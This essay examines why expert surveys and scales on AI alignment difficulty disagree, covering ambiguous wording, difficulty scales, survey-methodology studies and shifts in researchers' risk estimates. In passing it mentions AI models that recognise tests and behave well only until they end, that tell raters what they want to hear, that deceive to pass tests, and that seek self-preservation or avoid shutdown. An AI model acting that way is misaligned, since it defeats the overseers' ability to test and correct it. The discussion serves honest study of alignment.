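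Two sets of community polls in 2026 came closer to the subject but used looser terms. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, asked readers of an online forum whether "robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining", the first and longest stage of training a language model. One reader, Dawn Drescher, replied that people meant very different things by "alignment". Some meant an AI that follows a sophisticated theory of decision-making, which nobody yet knows how to build, while others meant only an AI that tries to act as a well-intentioned person would. Tidmarsh answered that "robust alignment" was deliberately vague so that voters could include their own views of how hard alignment is.

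That makes the poll quick to answer but difficult to interpret. A voter may agree because they think training methods are weak, or because they set a high standard for "robust". In July the organisers put further statements to the forum and to a panel of 14 alignment researchers. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (2026) added footnotes defining some terms, such as "useless" in a statement about safety tests. One reader, Vasco Grilo, wrote that his answers could still range from strongly disagree to strongly agree, depending on the definitions. He wanted questions precise enough for a public forecasting site, though he accepted that fewer people would then answer them. Another reader changed one answer "quite a lot" after a comment clarified what the organisers had meant.

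Even a precise survey question can cause confusion if the report misdescribes the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts who forecast AI progress. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the institute asked them what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress, then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. But an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects a fifth of the panel to call it slow, should answer 20% for the slow scenario despite thinking it has no chance of being right. These questions concern the speed of AI progress, but the same mistake could easily occur in a survey about alignment.

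### From trivial to impossible

The best-known difficulty scale is a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic. Its horizontal axis runs from trivial through steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP to impossible. Curves above the axis show how likely different groups think each difficulty is. Anthropic's curve has its main peak between steam engine and Apollo and a smaller one near impossible.

A curve shows uncertainty that a single answer would hide. But the diagram doesn't specify which system needs aligning, and people who use it have assumed different ones. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, takes it to be about superintelligent AI. Sammy Martin, who built a more detailed scale from it, applies it to "transformative" AI, which is AI powerful enough to greatly change the world. So a curve with two peaks could mean that its author is unsure how hard one problem is. It could also mean that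 the author has two systems in mind, and thinks aligning a human-level one is near the steam engine in difficulty and aligning a superintelligence is near impossible.

A 2026 LessWrong essay tried to measure Olah's marks in person-years. The figures given earlier for steam-engine safety (15,000 to 30,000) and for rocketry up to the end of Apollo (about three and a half million) come from it. The essay also gives AI models' estimates of how much work people had already done on AI safety. These ranged from 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with 10,000 as a middle value.

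Next he compared the fields at equal amounts of effort. Steam-engine safety had received 10,000 person-years of work by the 1880s and was nearly finished. Rocketry reached 10,000 person-years around 1950, when hardly anyone expected a Moon landing soon. He judged that AI safety was less advanced than steam-engine safety had been at that point, but more advanced than rocketry had been. He guessed that alignment is 10% to 20% done. Dividing the work so far by that share gives a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. The low end is within the range for steam engines, and the high end is far below the figure for Apollo.

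The comparison is rough for several reasons. The steam-engine figure covers only safety work, while the rocketry figure covers all the engineering. One reader objected that a researcher today gets more done in a year than one in the 19th century. The author replied that most progress on alignment had come in the last five years or so, and that his guess already reflected modern working methods. The marks also don't form a single scale, because P versus NP differs from the others in how few people are able to work on it, not in the amount of work.

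The projects also reached very different levels of safety. Six of the seven Apollo missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded, and three Apollo astronauts died. People rightly remember the programme as a triumph, but they would not accept a one-in-seven failure rate from a superintelligence if a failure would kill everyone. Anyone who says alignment is "as hard as Apollo" therefore also needs to state how much risk is acceptable, because Apollo's level of effort may be far too little to meet a stricter limit.

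Dickens made a related objection about the steam engine. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger used Olah's diagram and placed alignment near its easy end if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. Hubinger expected people to manage that, but Dickens did not. Dickens pointed to Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 and is said to have driven it into a wall. The vehicle had no brakes, which earlier steam machines had not needed. Engineers could learn from that crash and add brakes, but Dickens argues that if the first superintelligence lacks something equally simple, people may not survive to add it.

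The person-years spent on steam engines thus reflect what engineers learned from many survivable accidents. Without those accidents, they would have needed more theory and testing, or more luck. Dickens also thinks a company might know how to align its system and still skip the work to beat a rival. Even if alignment were easy and methods developed on weak systems worked on superintelligence, he would put the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10%.

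His argument is weaker if dangerous systems fail in the same ways as the safe ones before them, because developers could then discover the flaws in systems that can't kill anyone. He doubts the failures will be the same, since people can't predict how something much smarter than they are will think. Hubinger's optimism covered only problems that are easy to detect, so the two men disagree more about whether the last problems will resemble the earlier ones than about the steam engine comparison.

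### Ten levels of technique

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) replaces Olah's comparisons with a list of methods. Each level is defined by the method that would be enough to align transformative AI.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the system a clearly bad goal |
| 2 | Careful training on human ratings of the system's behaviour |
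| 3 | Adding ratings by AI models, to cover unusual cases |
| 4 | Oversight methods that let people and AI judge work that people can't judge alone |
| 5 | The same, with AI systems helping to invent better oversight |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the system's internal computations |
| 7 | Experiments on contained systems that could be catastrophic if they escaped |
| 8 | A theory of misalignment worked out in advance, because experiments come too late or are too dangerous |
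| 9 | A new kind of AI that doesn't use deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

Martin assumes that above level 3, a system that gets perfect ratings from people has probably learned to tell them what they want to hear, and that above level 7, capability jumps so suddenly that methods tested on earlier systems stop working. The numbers give only an order, so level 8 isn't necessarily twice as hard as level 4. Martin suspects that the steps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are especially large, and says he could be wrong about the order.

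The list helps explain some disagreements, because researchers who expect different levels can see the same project as useful or harmful. Better training on human ratings helps solve alignment if level 2 is enough, but if the true level is 6, it may make systems more capable and hide their faults.

Martin's own example suggests that one difficulty level usually can't describe both a human-level and a superhuman system. He thought GPT-4 probably needed methods between levels 2 and 3, and that its successor might need level 5. On that view each system has its own level, so a claim like "alignment is level 5" is incomplete unless it specifies the system.

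A single number can describe the difficulty of alignment if one method works at every capability level. If training on human ratings could align arbitrarily powerful systems, the difficulty would be level 2 for all of them. Level 10, at the other end of the scale, means that aligning a superintelligence is impossible. The methods of level 2 could still align a human-level assistant, so someone could consistently answer level 10 for superintelligence and level 2 for the assistant.

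The higher levels also assume more capable systems. Level 4 concerns problems that unaided people can't supervise, and level 8 concerns superintelligent systems, so a weak system can hardly belong at level 8, however badly it behaves. Two people who answer 3 and 8 may therefore disagree about methods, or they may be thinking of systems with very different capabilities.

Martin recognised part of this problem when he distinguished two meanings of aligning a system "well enough". In the first, a method keeps working however intelligent systems become. In the second, it need only work on systems powerful enough to reduce the overall danger from unaligned AI, for example by doing alignment research or improving cyber defences. He noted that people disagree about how capable such a system would have to be. Leike's automated researcher is meant to succeed in the second sense, so Leike could rate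 the difficulty of aligning it as moderate without claiming that his methods would work on every later system.

### High impact tasks

A 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, develops the second meaning. It defines "high impact tasks" as tasks that would greatly change the situation and reduce the total risk from AI. Difficulty is then how hard it is to build an AI that can do enough of these tasks and that people can trust to do them. Because the AI has to do each task in particular circumstances, this definition specifies part of the deployment setting as well as a minimum capability.

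The essay's example tasks vary so much that they only partly specify how capable the AI must be and what it must be permitted to do. They include making computer systems secure against any attacker, designing vaccines that spread from person to person, and building molecular-scale machines that can copy themselves. An AI that does the first may need much less ability and far fewer permissions than one that does the last. The essay also requires that people be "confident" in the system, but doesn't specify how confident.

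According to the essay, difficulty depends on the design of the AI, the tasks it must do, and how much feedback it needs in training to do them as intended. Two equally capable systems may need different methods if their designs differ. For example, training with AI ratings might be enough for a language model but fail for an equally capable agent that learned mainly by pursuing rewards.

Stephen McAleese, another researcher, suggested showing difficulty on two axes, one for how hard the tasks are and one for how complex the feedback is. The essay rejects this, arguing that the two go together because people who think alignment needs complex feedback also tend to think that only very powerful AI can make the world safe. They expect other developers to release dangerous systems, so they want a stronger defence.

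That may be true of most people in the debate, though the essay admits it isn't true of all, and it is a poor reason to combine the two quantities. Suppose one researcher thinks simple feedback is enough for any given task, but only extremely powerful AI will make the world safe. Another thinks modest AI is enough to make the world safe, but aligning even modest AI takes very complex feedback. Both might choose level 5. Separate axes would show that they disagree about both how powerful AI must be and how complex the feedback must be.

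Automated alignment research complicates the scale further. In reply to a reader, one of the essay's authors said that if an AI can do all the remaining alignment work, the scale should measure the difficulty of aligning that AI researcher, not the systems it goes on to align. This makes clear which system to rate and may make the rated difficulty much lower. It also assumes that handing the work over to the AI succeeds, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt.

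### The choices side by side

The table lists what people are told to assume in each survey or scale. None of them specifies a maximum acceptable probability of harm, so the fourth column shows the outcome or standard of success instead.

| Survey or scale | System | Setting | Outcome or standard | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, difficulty | "Advanced AI" | Not stated | Hardness relative to other AI problems | Not stated |
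| Grace and colleagues, long-run impact | At least better than human workers at every task | Not stated | From extremely good to extremely bad | Not stated |
| Grace and colleagues, extinction | Future or "advanced" AI | Not stated | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Not stated |
| Bensinger, first question | "Highly capable" AI | Not stated | Future drastically worse | Compared with a huge research effort |
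| Bensinger, second question | Not stated | Whatever people deploy | Future drastically worse | Not stated |
| Clarke and colleagues | Any AI | Includes misuse | Existential catastrophe | Reduced in one version |
| Berg and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Alignment "solved" | Current research |
| Field | Better than the best scientists, in some items | Not stated | Varies by item | Not stated |
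| Brazilek and colleagues, pretraining item | Not stated | Not stated | "Robust" alignment | Not stated |
| Olah's diagram | Not settled | Not stated | Not stated | Compared with past projects |
| Martin | Transformative AI | A laboratory or the wider world | Lower overall risk from AI | Kind of method |
| *How difficult is AI Alignment?* | Able to do high impact tasks | Partly set by the task | Lower overall risk from AI | Kind of feedback |

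Readers can fill some of these gaps by applying their own risk threshold to a probability or, sometimes, by guessing the capability level from a respondent's other answers. The setting is harder to recover. If a respondent in 2023 called alignment "harder" than other problems, that answer doesn't show whether they pictured an assistant whose work people check or an agent running a company by itself.

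## How much disagreement comes from answering different questions?

Survey researchers have measured how often people answer a different question from the one the designers meant, usually on subjects much simpler than AI. For *How Unclear Terms Affect Survey Data* (1992), Floyd Fowler recorded test interviews using questions from health surveys and picked out seven questions with terms that respondents understood in different ways. One asked how many days a week people had butter, and some respondents counted margarine. When Fowler reworded the question to exclude margarine, more people said they never had butter.

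### Ordinary words, different answers

Fowler's experiment showed that one unclear word can change a survey's results, but it couldn't show how many individual answers were wrong, because he didn't know what people really ate. Conrad and Schober, in *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, avoided this problem by giving about 40 people fictional floor plans, receipts and short stories to base their answers on. Professional interviewers phoned them and asked 12 questions from US government surveys, whose official definitions determined the correct answers.

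Half the cases were straightforward and half were deliberately awkward. For instance, one question was how many half bathrooms a house had, and the awkward floor plan showed a small room with one fixture, although a half bathroom officially needs two.

Some interviewers could only read out the question and repeat it, while others could also explain it in their own words. In straightforward cases, respondents with either kind of interviewer gave the right answer at least 97% of the time. In awkward cases, they were right 28% of the time without explanations and 87% with them. The explanations more than tripled the length of a typical interview. Even when respondents were free to ask for help, they did so in only 39% of awkward cases, and interviewers had to volunteer most of the explanations.

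The 28% doesn't measure how often people misunderstand real surveys, because the experimenters chose the awkward cases. For *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (2000), Conrad and Schober therefore interviewed people across the United States twice about their own lives, without explaining the questions the first time. They report in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* that people changed 22% of their answers when the second interviewer could explain the questions, and 11% when the interviewer couldn't. Some answers change whenever people hear a question again, so the explanations account for the difference of about 11 percentage points.

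Misreading a question doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The same review describes a study in which 125 New Yorkers answered a government survey about tobacco. They then explained how they had understood its terms and answered again using the official definitions. In 59% of cases, a respondent's understanding differed from the official one in at least one way. Respondents changed their answers in 45% of those cases, or about 27% of all cases.

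One survey used the question "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" to separate smokers from non-smokers. Some people counted cigars or marijuana, and others left out cigarettes they hadn't bought themselves. These different readings put about 10% of respondents in the wrong group. *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* reports that in 131 interviews about tobacco, 12% of respondents changed their answer to this question after seeing the definition. It also reports that some attempts to explain terms failed or made people's understanding worse.

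A vague question about alignment most affects people who think the answer depends on the system. A researcher who thinks all AI systems are safe, or that all of them will end in disaster, gives the same answer whichever system the question means, just as someone who has never smoked anything answers "no" to "Do you smoke?" whatever kind of smoking the question means.

### From smoking to expert opinion

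The abstract words in opinion questions can be even vaguer. Smith, of the National Opinion Research Center, found that people used "confidence" in four senses, including trust and capability. He cites another study in which "big government" had four meanings, including the welfare state and bureaucracy.

Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, tested whether explaining survey questions changes people's answers about opinions as well as facts. After 490 people finished a standard telephone survey, they were asked ten of its questions again, with explanations now available to half of them. Those who could get explanations changed 27.8% of their answers to opinion questions, compared with 19.7% for the others. On factual questions, the figures were 9.0% and 6.8%.

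Most of the effect on opinions came from explaining the answer options. People changed 40% of their answers when interviewers could define labels such as "extremely risky", compared with 23% when interviewers couldn't. Defining terms in the question made little difference. The experiment had only five opinion questions, and one definition oddly said that "extremely risky" drowsy driving causes an accident every time, but the pattern remained when the researchers left that question out.

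"Hard" and "much harder" are labels of the same kind, so two AI researchers with the same beliefs could easily choose different ones. People in the experiment also changed almost a fifth of their opinions when they heard the same question again later in the call, which suggests that some differences between answers reflect neither wording nor settled belief.

Other findings may not carry over to experts. A government can decide what counts as a half bathroom, but no authority decides what counts as alignment, so respondents who read the word differently haven't necessarily made a mistake. Researchers would also find it harder to show that an explanation had improved an opinion. In the national study, Conrad and Schober could check the purchases behind people's answers. According to Hubbard and colleagues, 95% of the "yes" answers fitted the official definitions when interviewers could explain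 the question, and 57% when they couldn't. Researchers can't check a belief about superintelligence this way, and an explanation might push respondents towards its writer's view.

Experts may notice an ambiguity that the public would miss, and some readers of the 2026 community polls did notice one. Or experts may have used "alignment" in one sense for so long that they overlook the others. Survey designers rarely find out which of these is happening. Hinck, King and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, say that few survey researchers test beforehand whether people understand their questions as intended.

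### What 97 AI researchers had in mind

Long interviews can show what people assumed when they answered. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. One example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people.

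At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers called the argument valid and 58 called it invalid. Only 95 answered, so at least 18 said both.

Some objections filled in details that the argument had left out. Several researchers said that perfect alignment isn't needed. They were objecting to the word "exactly", and might still have agreed that a badly misaligned system would be dangerous. Others said that companies would test systems and add safeguards before releasing them, which is an assumption about the setting. Others expected the problem to be solved during normal AI development, which is an assumption about effort. Seven said they would need to know what type of advanced AI the interviewer meant.

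Adding these details to the question would remove only some of the disagreement. Even if the question said that the company tests its system thoroughly before release, two researchers might still disagree about what testing can achieve. One might expect the tests to reveal any dangerous flaw, while the other might expect the system to recognise the tests and behave well until they were over.

Some people may also have been judging whether highly intelligent systems will ever exist. The argument is about what such systems would do, so someone can accept it without expecting anyone to build them. Yet researchers who thought advanced AI would never arrive were less likely to call the argument valid. They may have been answering "should we worry about this?" instead, though they may also have had other reasons to reject the argument.

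We can't tell from these interviews how common each assumption is. One person labelled most of the answers, and nobody systematically checked the labels. Gates also varied the questions between interviews. The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out, and researchers may raise different objections now.

### Tools and agents

Field used 42 of these interviews to write the nine statements in his 2025 survey. He had an AI model pull out the main objections and arguments, then turned the most common ones into statements that people could accept or reject. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics. Only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme he ran the survey through.

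The respondents fell into two loose groups. The first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they wanted developers to move more slowly.

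Field concludes that some disagreement about AI safety stems from different ideas of what AI is. If so, some of the disagreement may be only apparent. One respondent said the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

But the two groups also disagree about the future. People can picture equally capable AIs and still disagree about whether those AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives.

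Field also asked how well respondents knew four concepts from AI safety:

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | Getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
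| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

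People who were familiar with these ideas were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

That is possible, but Field's survey can't establish it. Sceptics may see little reason to read about a danger they don't believe in, and safety researchers know the vocabulary because they chose to work on the problem. The links between knowing safety concepts and holding particular beliefs are also weak. In the strongest that he reports, familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers about switching AI off. Field also had respondents read a short passage, for most of them a warning about AI or another technology, and their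 opinions changed only slightly.

Another of his results shows how a vague word can make people seem to disagree more than they do. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. The two views are compatible. Someone who puts the risk at 3% and often hears claims of 50% will think others overstate it, but may still think 3% is far too high a risk to accept.

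### Taking away the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides mean different things by a word. His test is for them to stop using the word and try to state their disagreement in other terms. If they find a statement from the original dispute that one accepts and the other rejects, at least some of the disagreement is real. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably only about the word.

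Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never passes its front, then its side, then its back. Once people describe this without the words "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

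The test would also settle a dispute between two researchers who share the same beliefs about AI but picture different systems. One calls alignment easy because they are picturing a supervised assistant, while the other calls it hard because they are picturing an autonomous superhuman system. If they couldn't use the words "alignment", "easy" and "hard", both would have to estimate the chance that each system causes a catastrophe, and they would find that they agreed.

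Actual disputes about alignment rarely disappear so completely. Leike and his critics could discuss automated alignment research without using either word and would still disagree about whether people could tell when its evidence of safety was wrong. The argument between Hubinger and Greenblatt over current models seems to be partly about words, since Hubinger was judging a model's values and Greenblatt its working habits.

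The replacement words may be ambiguous too. "Catastrophe" could mean a thousand deaths or the end of humanity, and "supervised" could mean that a person reads every line or glances at a summary once a day. The two researchers would have to repeat the test until they were confident that they understood each other. The test also requires them to talk to each other, so it can't be used on answers from an old survey. And it may not reveal an existing belief, because a researcher who has never thought about a particular system and setting might have to form an opinion on the spot.

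### When a word decides what people do

A dispute about a word can still matter a great deal. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell discuss two speakers who argue about whether waterboarding is torture. One uses a definition that includes it and the other uses one that doesn't, so each may be right in their own sense of the word. They still disagree about how people ought to use "torture", which matters because laws and moral rules forbid torture. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of argument a metalinguistic negotiation.

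"Aligned enough" can work the same way. Suppose two officials agree that a system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The one who would accept a 5% risk calls it aligned enough, and the one who would accept only 1% doesn't. Their disagreement is about whether the company should release the system. If their government allows the release only of systems that are "aligned enough", whoever defines the phrase also decides whether this system can be released.

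Chalmers's test would also reveal this disagreement, as long as the officials could use the word "should". If they couldn't say "aligned enough", they would still disagree about whether the company should release the system. Chalmers accepts that some disputes may come down to words like "ought", which people can't replace with anything simpler.

Stating a risk threshold in the question therefore settles only part of the officials' dispute. If an interviewer asks how much work it would take to bring the risk below 1%, the officials may give the same answer. But they will still disagree about whether 1% is the right limit, and evidence about AI systems won't settle that by itself.

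Plunkett and Sundell's account fits public arguments about whether a model is safe enough to release better than it fits survey answers. People can use a word in an unusual sense without arguing for that sense. A survey respondent, for example, may assume a strict threshold only because it was the first that came to mind.

### A disagreement that survived definitions

The strongest evidence that people really disagree comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views of the risk from AI for this study. The worried half were mostly specialists in AI or its risks. The sceptical half were mostly superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

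Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover, with numerical limits for what counted as a collapse. Many participants spent dozens of hours reading and debating. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%, so the worried group's was still more than 160 times as high.

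The institute found little sign that the two sides had failed to engage with or understand each other. It also looked for questions that could be settled before 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But participants' forecasts implied that the answer would close only a small part of the gap.

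The two groups' expectations for the longer run differed more. The sceptics generally expected very powerful AI to take longer to arrive, and thought people would have time to respond to problems. They also thought it would be very difficult to kill everyone. In weighing evidence, they relied more on how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group relied more on arguments that AI is unlike earlier technologies.

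The groups' answers were closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a severe decline in human wellbeing. The median estimate was 40% among the worried and 30% among the sceptics. Describing one group as worried and the other as sceptical doesn't show how close these answers were. Because both the period and the outcomes had changed, we can't tell how much each narrowed the gap.

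These results show that people can still disagree very widely when a question defines the outcome and the date. But they may not disagree as much about how hard alignment is, because the main question specified neither how capable AI would be by 2100 nor how people would use it. A sceptic might think that aligning a superintelligence would be extremely hard and still give the outcome a tiny probability because they don't expect one to be built this century.

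The institute also chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between these groups will be larger than the gap between typical researchers. We can learn from the collaboration whether discussion and definitions are enough to end a sharp disagreement, but not how common such disagreements are.

### Why nobody knows the share

How much of a disagreement is only apparent depends on who reads the question in which way, as well as on how much the readings differ. Measuring the differences between readings is therefore not enough to find the apparent part.

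Let b be the answer a person would give to one agreed indexed question. Let q be the amount by which their answer to the vague question differs because they pictured another system or setting. Their answer to the vague question is then b + q. The spread of answers across people, measured as variance, is

Var(b + q) = Var(b) + Var(q) + 2 Cov(b, q).

The covariance, Cov(b, q), is positive if people who would give high answers to the indexed question also tend to picture more dangerous systems, and negative if they tend to picture safer ones.

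Suppose, with invented numbers, that Var(b) and Var(q) are both 4. If their covariance is 2, the vague question produces a variance of 12. The indexed question would reduce this to 4, so two-thirds of the original spread was only apparent. If the covariance is −2, both questions produce a variance of 4, so indexing leaves the total unchanged. If it is −3, the vague question produces a variance of only 2, and indexing doubles it by revealing real disagreement that the vague question had hidden.

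Field's groups suggest that the covariance may be positive, since the people who worry more also seem to picture more independent systems. But he didn't ask anyone to judge the same system in two settings, so his data can't show how large it is. The wording experiments by AI Impacts can't show this either. They compared different groups of people, so they show how wording changes the average answer but not how individuals would have answered another version.

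To measure how much of the disagreement comes from answering different questions, someone would have to ask the same researchers both a vague question about how difficult alignment is and a set of questions that specify the capability level, use and acceptable risk. No published study appears to have done this.

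## When estimates change, has the problem changed or only the question?

The average answer to a vague question can change from one year to the next because people picture different systems, even if nobody has changed their mind about any one system. This apparent change of opinion would disappear if the question specified the capability level, setting and acceptable risk.

New AI models are one reason estimates change, because they affect what people picture when they answer. Someone answering a question about "advanced AI" in 2016 may have pictured a machine that nobody knew how to build. Ten years later, the same person might picture the assistant they used that morning and give a more reassuring answer. If they had read about models proving famous theorems, they might instead picture something far more powerful and give a more worrying answer.

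People also let AI systems do more on their own. In 2023, using AI mostly meant typing a question and reading the reply, but by 2026 it often meant leaving agents to work for hours. If we use the invented risks from the first section, someone who starts picturing an autonomous human-level system instead of a supervised one will raise their answer from 0.1% to 2%.

Tolerance for risk can change too. If people come to accept more risk because they want AI's benefits, more of them will call alignment "solved" or "on track", even if their estimates of the probability of catastrophe stay the same.

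### Separating the two kinds of change

Suppose that in year one, 80% of a survey's respondents picture an autonomous superhuman system and 20% picture a supervised human-level one. They all agree that the risks are 30% and 0.1%. The average answer is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 24.02%.

In year two, only 40% picture the superhuman system and 60% the human-level one, so the average falls to 12.06%. A newspaper could report that experts' fears had halved, although nobody had changed their mind.

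Now suppose that respondents also lower their risk estimate for the superhuman system from 30% to 25%. The average in year two is then 10.06%, which is 13.96 percentage points lower than in year one. Changing the mix of systems alone lowers the average by 11.96 points, and then changing the risk estimate lowers it by another 2.00.

In general, let w be the share of respondents who picture a given system and r the average risk they give it, with 1 and 2 marking the years. Adding up over all the systems,

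change in the average = Σ(w₂ − w₁)r₁ + Σw₂(r₂ − r₁).

The first sum is the effect of the changed mix, and the second is the effect of changed belief. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955 to compare rates, such as death rates, between populations that differ in composition. Economists use a similar method named after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who applied it to pay gaps in 1973.

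The division depends on the weights. If we change the risk first, 80% of respondents are still picturing the superhuman system, so the change in belief lowers the average by 4.00 points and the change in mix accounts for the remaining 9.96. Averaging the two methods gives 3.00 and 10.96. Changed belief therefore explains 14%, 29% or 21% of the drop. None of these figures is uniquely correct, so anyone who reports such a division should say which weights they used. In this example, the mix explains most of the drop whichever weights we choose.

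To use the method, researchers need to know which system and setting each respondent had in mind each year, and how much risk they assigned to it. None of the surveys described earlier collected this information.

Even with that information, the method can count a change in who pictures which system as a change in belief. Suppose half the people who pictured the superhuman system in year one put its risk at 20% and half put it at 40%, for an average of 30%. If everyone who said 20% then switches to picturing the human-level system, everyone still picturing the superhuman one says 40%. The method would show changed belief raising the average by four points, although again nobody had changed their mind. Researchers could detect this by following the same people from year to year.

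People may also picture different systems because they have learned more about what companies will build. If they have good reason to expect supervised assistants instead of autonomous superhuman systems, the danger has fallen, even though neither kind of system has become easier to align.

### Why more researchers said "much harder"

The share of AI researchers who said the problem Stuart Russell described was "much harder" than other problems in AI rose from 9% in 2016 to 26% in 2022. It was 21% in 2023, according to Grace and colleagues.

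The rise from 9% to 26% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the fall from 26% to 21% could easily be, if this question received about as many answers as another in the same surveys. That other question, about AI safety research, received 167 answers in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023.

Changes in the sample are harder to rule out. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at two conferences in its 2016 and 2022 surveys, then expanded to six venues in 2023, so the expansion can't explain the earlier rise. It probably doesn't explain the later fall either, since Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among researchers from the new and original venues. But the field grew quickly between 2016 and 2022, and many of the researchers publishing at the two original conferences in 2022 were newcomers. Background can affect answers. In all three surveys, people with first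 degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task much sooner than people with first degrees from North America did. Kitagawa's method could show how much of a trend comes from a changing mix of backgrounds.

Respondents may also have begun to picture more powerful systems, but the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. In 2016, they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date had hardly changed by the 2022 survey, when it was 2060, but it moved up to 2047 a year later. If faster progress had made people picture more powerful systems and therefore call alignment harder, most of the rise should have come after 2022. Instead, the share saying "much harder" nearly tripled before 2022 and then slipped. The slip could be due to chance, or to ChatGPT, which came out between the last two surveys and may have led some respondents to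 picture a helpful assistant.

The question was worded as a comparison with other problems in AI, so another possible explanation is that alignment seemed harder only because those problems had become easier. However, respondents in the later surveys expected AI to manage 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey later than the 2016 respondents had expected, so they don't seem to have thought that the rest of the field was progressing faster than expected.

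Much of the rise probably reflects a real change of opinion, since answers to related questions changed in the same direction. The share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Respondents also came to see Russell's problem as more important.

Yet the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three surveys. The two results are compatible, because a researcher may decide that alignment takes more work than they had thought and also expect more people to do that work. In the terms used earlier, that researcher's estimate of D has risen, while their estimate of R, at the effort they expect, has stayed the same.

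### Dalrymple's falling estimate

In January 2026 David Dalrymple, then a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reported that the new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. If the old figure allowed for some progress, the fall would be more striking, because assuming no progress should raise the estimated risk.

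Dalrymple described how his views had changed in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue with Vals, and again in July in *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He once assumed that very intelligent machines would also be wise. He changed his mind when AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games, became better than an earlier version that had learned from people. This convinced him that a machine could be brilliant at strategy without having any human values. Language models later reassured him, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing before developers train them to pursue goals.

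This revision comes partly from a change in the kind of system Dalrymple is judging. He still regards AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, as a compelling example of how to build a cold, amoral optimiser, and his opinion of such systems has hardly changed. But he now expects companies to build a different kind, and he has good evidence for this because he can see what they are building.

He also changed his mind about language models. He told the podcast that he had been looking for signs of wisdom in new models since GPT-2 and had generally found none until 2025. OpenAI's o3 struck him as "a pathological liar", but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 seemed to him to be heading in the right direction.

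His explanation starts from experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code also began praising Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single scale, so training can move a model's whole character along it. Training on human writing moves a model slightly towards good, and rewarding virtuous behaviour moves it further. Rewarding a model only for passing tests can move it the other way, because deception is one way to pass.

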